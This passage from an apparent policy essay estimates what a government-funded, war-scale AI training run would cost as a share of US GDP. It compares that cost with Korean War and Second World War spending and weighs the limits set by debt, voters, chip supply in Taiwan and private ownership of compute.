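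An AI project costing one percent of GDP a year would equal about a ninth of the increase during the Korean War. Cotra's ceiling is harder to reach, because it applies to the amortised cost of one run. An 8.6-month run at that ceiling needs a system worth about $1.8 trillion. Building it over three years would cost 1.8 percent of GDP a year, about a fifth of the Korean increase. A 100-day run would need a $4.8 trillion system, which would cost almost 5 percent of GDP a year over the same three years. That is more than half of the Korean increase, and about eight times the share of GDP that the United States spent each year on tanks in the Second World War.

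A government would therefore need to fear a rival's AI about as much as American leaders feared the Soviet Union in 1950, and to believe that one huge training run was the right response. The first condition seems quite possible, but the second is less likely because a rival's lead might come from better algorithms, more experiments or wider use of AI in its armed forces. A government that wanted to catch up could sensibly spend most of its money on those instead.

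A rival's lead in AI is also harder to see than an army crossing a border. AI test scores are public, but experts disagree about what they mean for military power, and the most capable systems may be secret. Leaders may not agree that their country is behind until the rival has used its AI to do something alarming.

### What could hold it back

Debt is a weak limit on a single project. US federal debt held by the public is now around 100 percent of GDP, compared with 44 percent in 1940, so the country has much less room to borrow for another war on the scale of the 1940s. But borrowing $326 billion would raise the debt by only one percent of GDP. At an illustrative 5 percent rate, the interest would be about $16 billion a year, or 0.05 percent of GDP. Debt would matter more if the government had to replace the chips every few years or was already borrowing for a war.

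Voters are a bigger obstacle in peacetime. One percent of GDP is a little under $1,000 for each American. During the war, people accepted income tax rates of 23 percent on very low earnings and 94 percent on the highest, but they were paying to win a war that almost everyone could see. After the war, defence spending fell from 37.5 percent of GDP in 1945 to 3.5 percent in 1948. In the 1990s the defence budget fell from 5.2 to 3.0 percent of GDP, so an AI project costing one percent of GDP a year would have used as much as a third of it. Even the Genesis Mission's tiny share has caused friction. According to Zhang, its head, Darío Gil, has had to push back on reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

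Even if voters accept high spending, the supply of chips limits what the money can buy. Most of the world's leading-edge chip factories are in Taiwan, where an American priority order has no legal force. In the Second World War, Italy and Japan depended on imported fuel and materials that their enemies could block. Italy never got military spending above 23 percent of national income, and Japan's economy collapsed soon after its spending reached 76 percent in 1944. A war over Taiwan could similarly cut off most of the chip supply just when the American government was willing to pay almost anything for it. China already faces a similar limit, because American export controls restrict its access to the best chips.

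The last obstacle is that private companies own the compute. In 1942 nobody owned a plant that could make enough uranium for a bomb, so the government had to build one. Today it could carry out a large training run sooner by using chips that companies already have. Those companies would lose customers, and they might resist as carmakers did in 1940, when executives feared that rivals who kept making cars would take their market. The car industry converted fully to war production only in 1942, after the United States entered the war.

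Renting the chips would be politically easier than seizing them and cheaper than buying them. Grok 4's training run cost about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, renting 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $130 billion, or 0.4 percent of this year's US GDP. A government might pay less if it could set prices, and would pay more if it had to outbid existing customers. Either way, a state could carry out a run hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's for less than one percent of GDP, if it could persuade or force the owners to hand over about half of the country's AI chips for 100 days.
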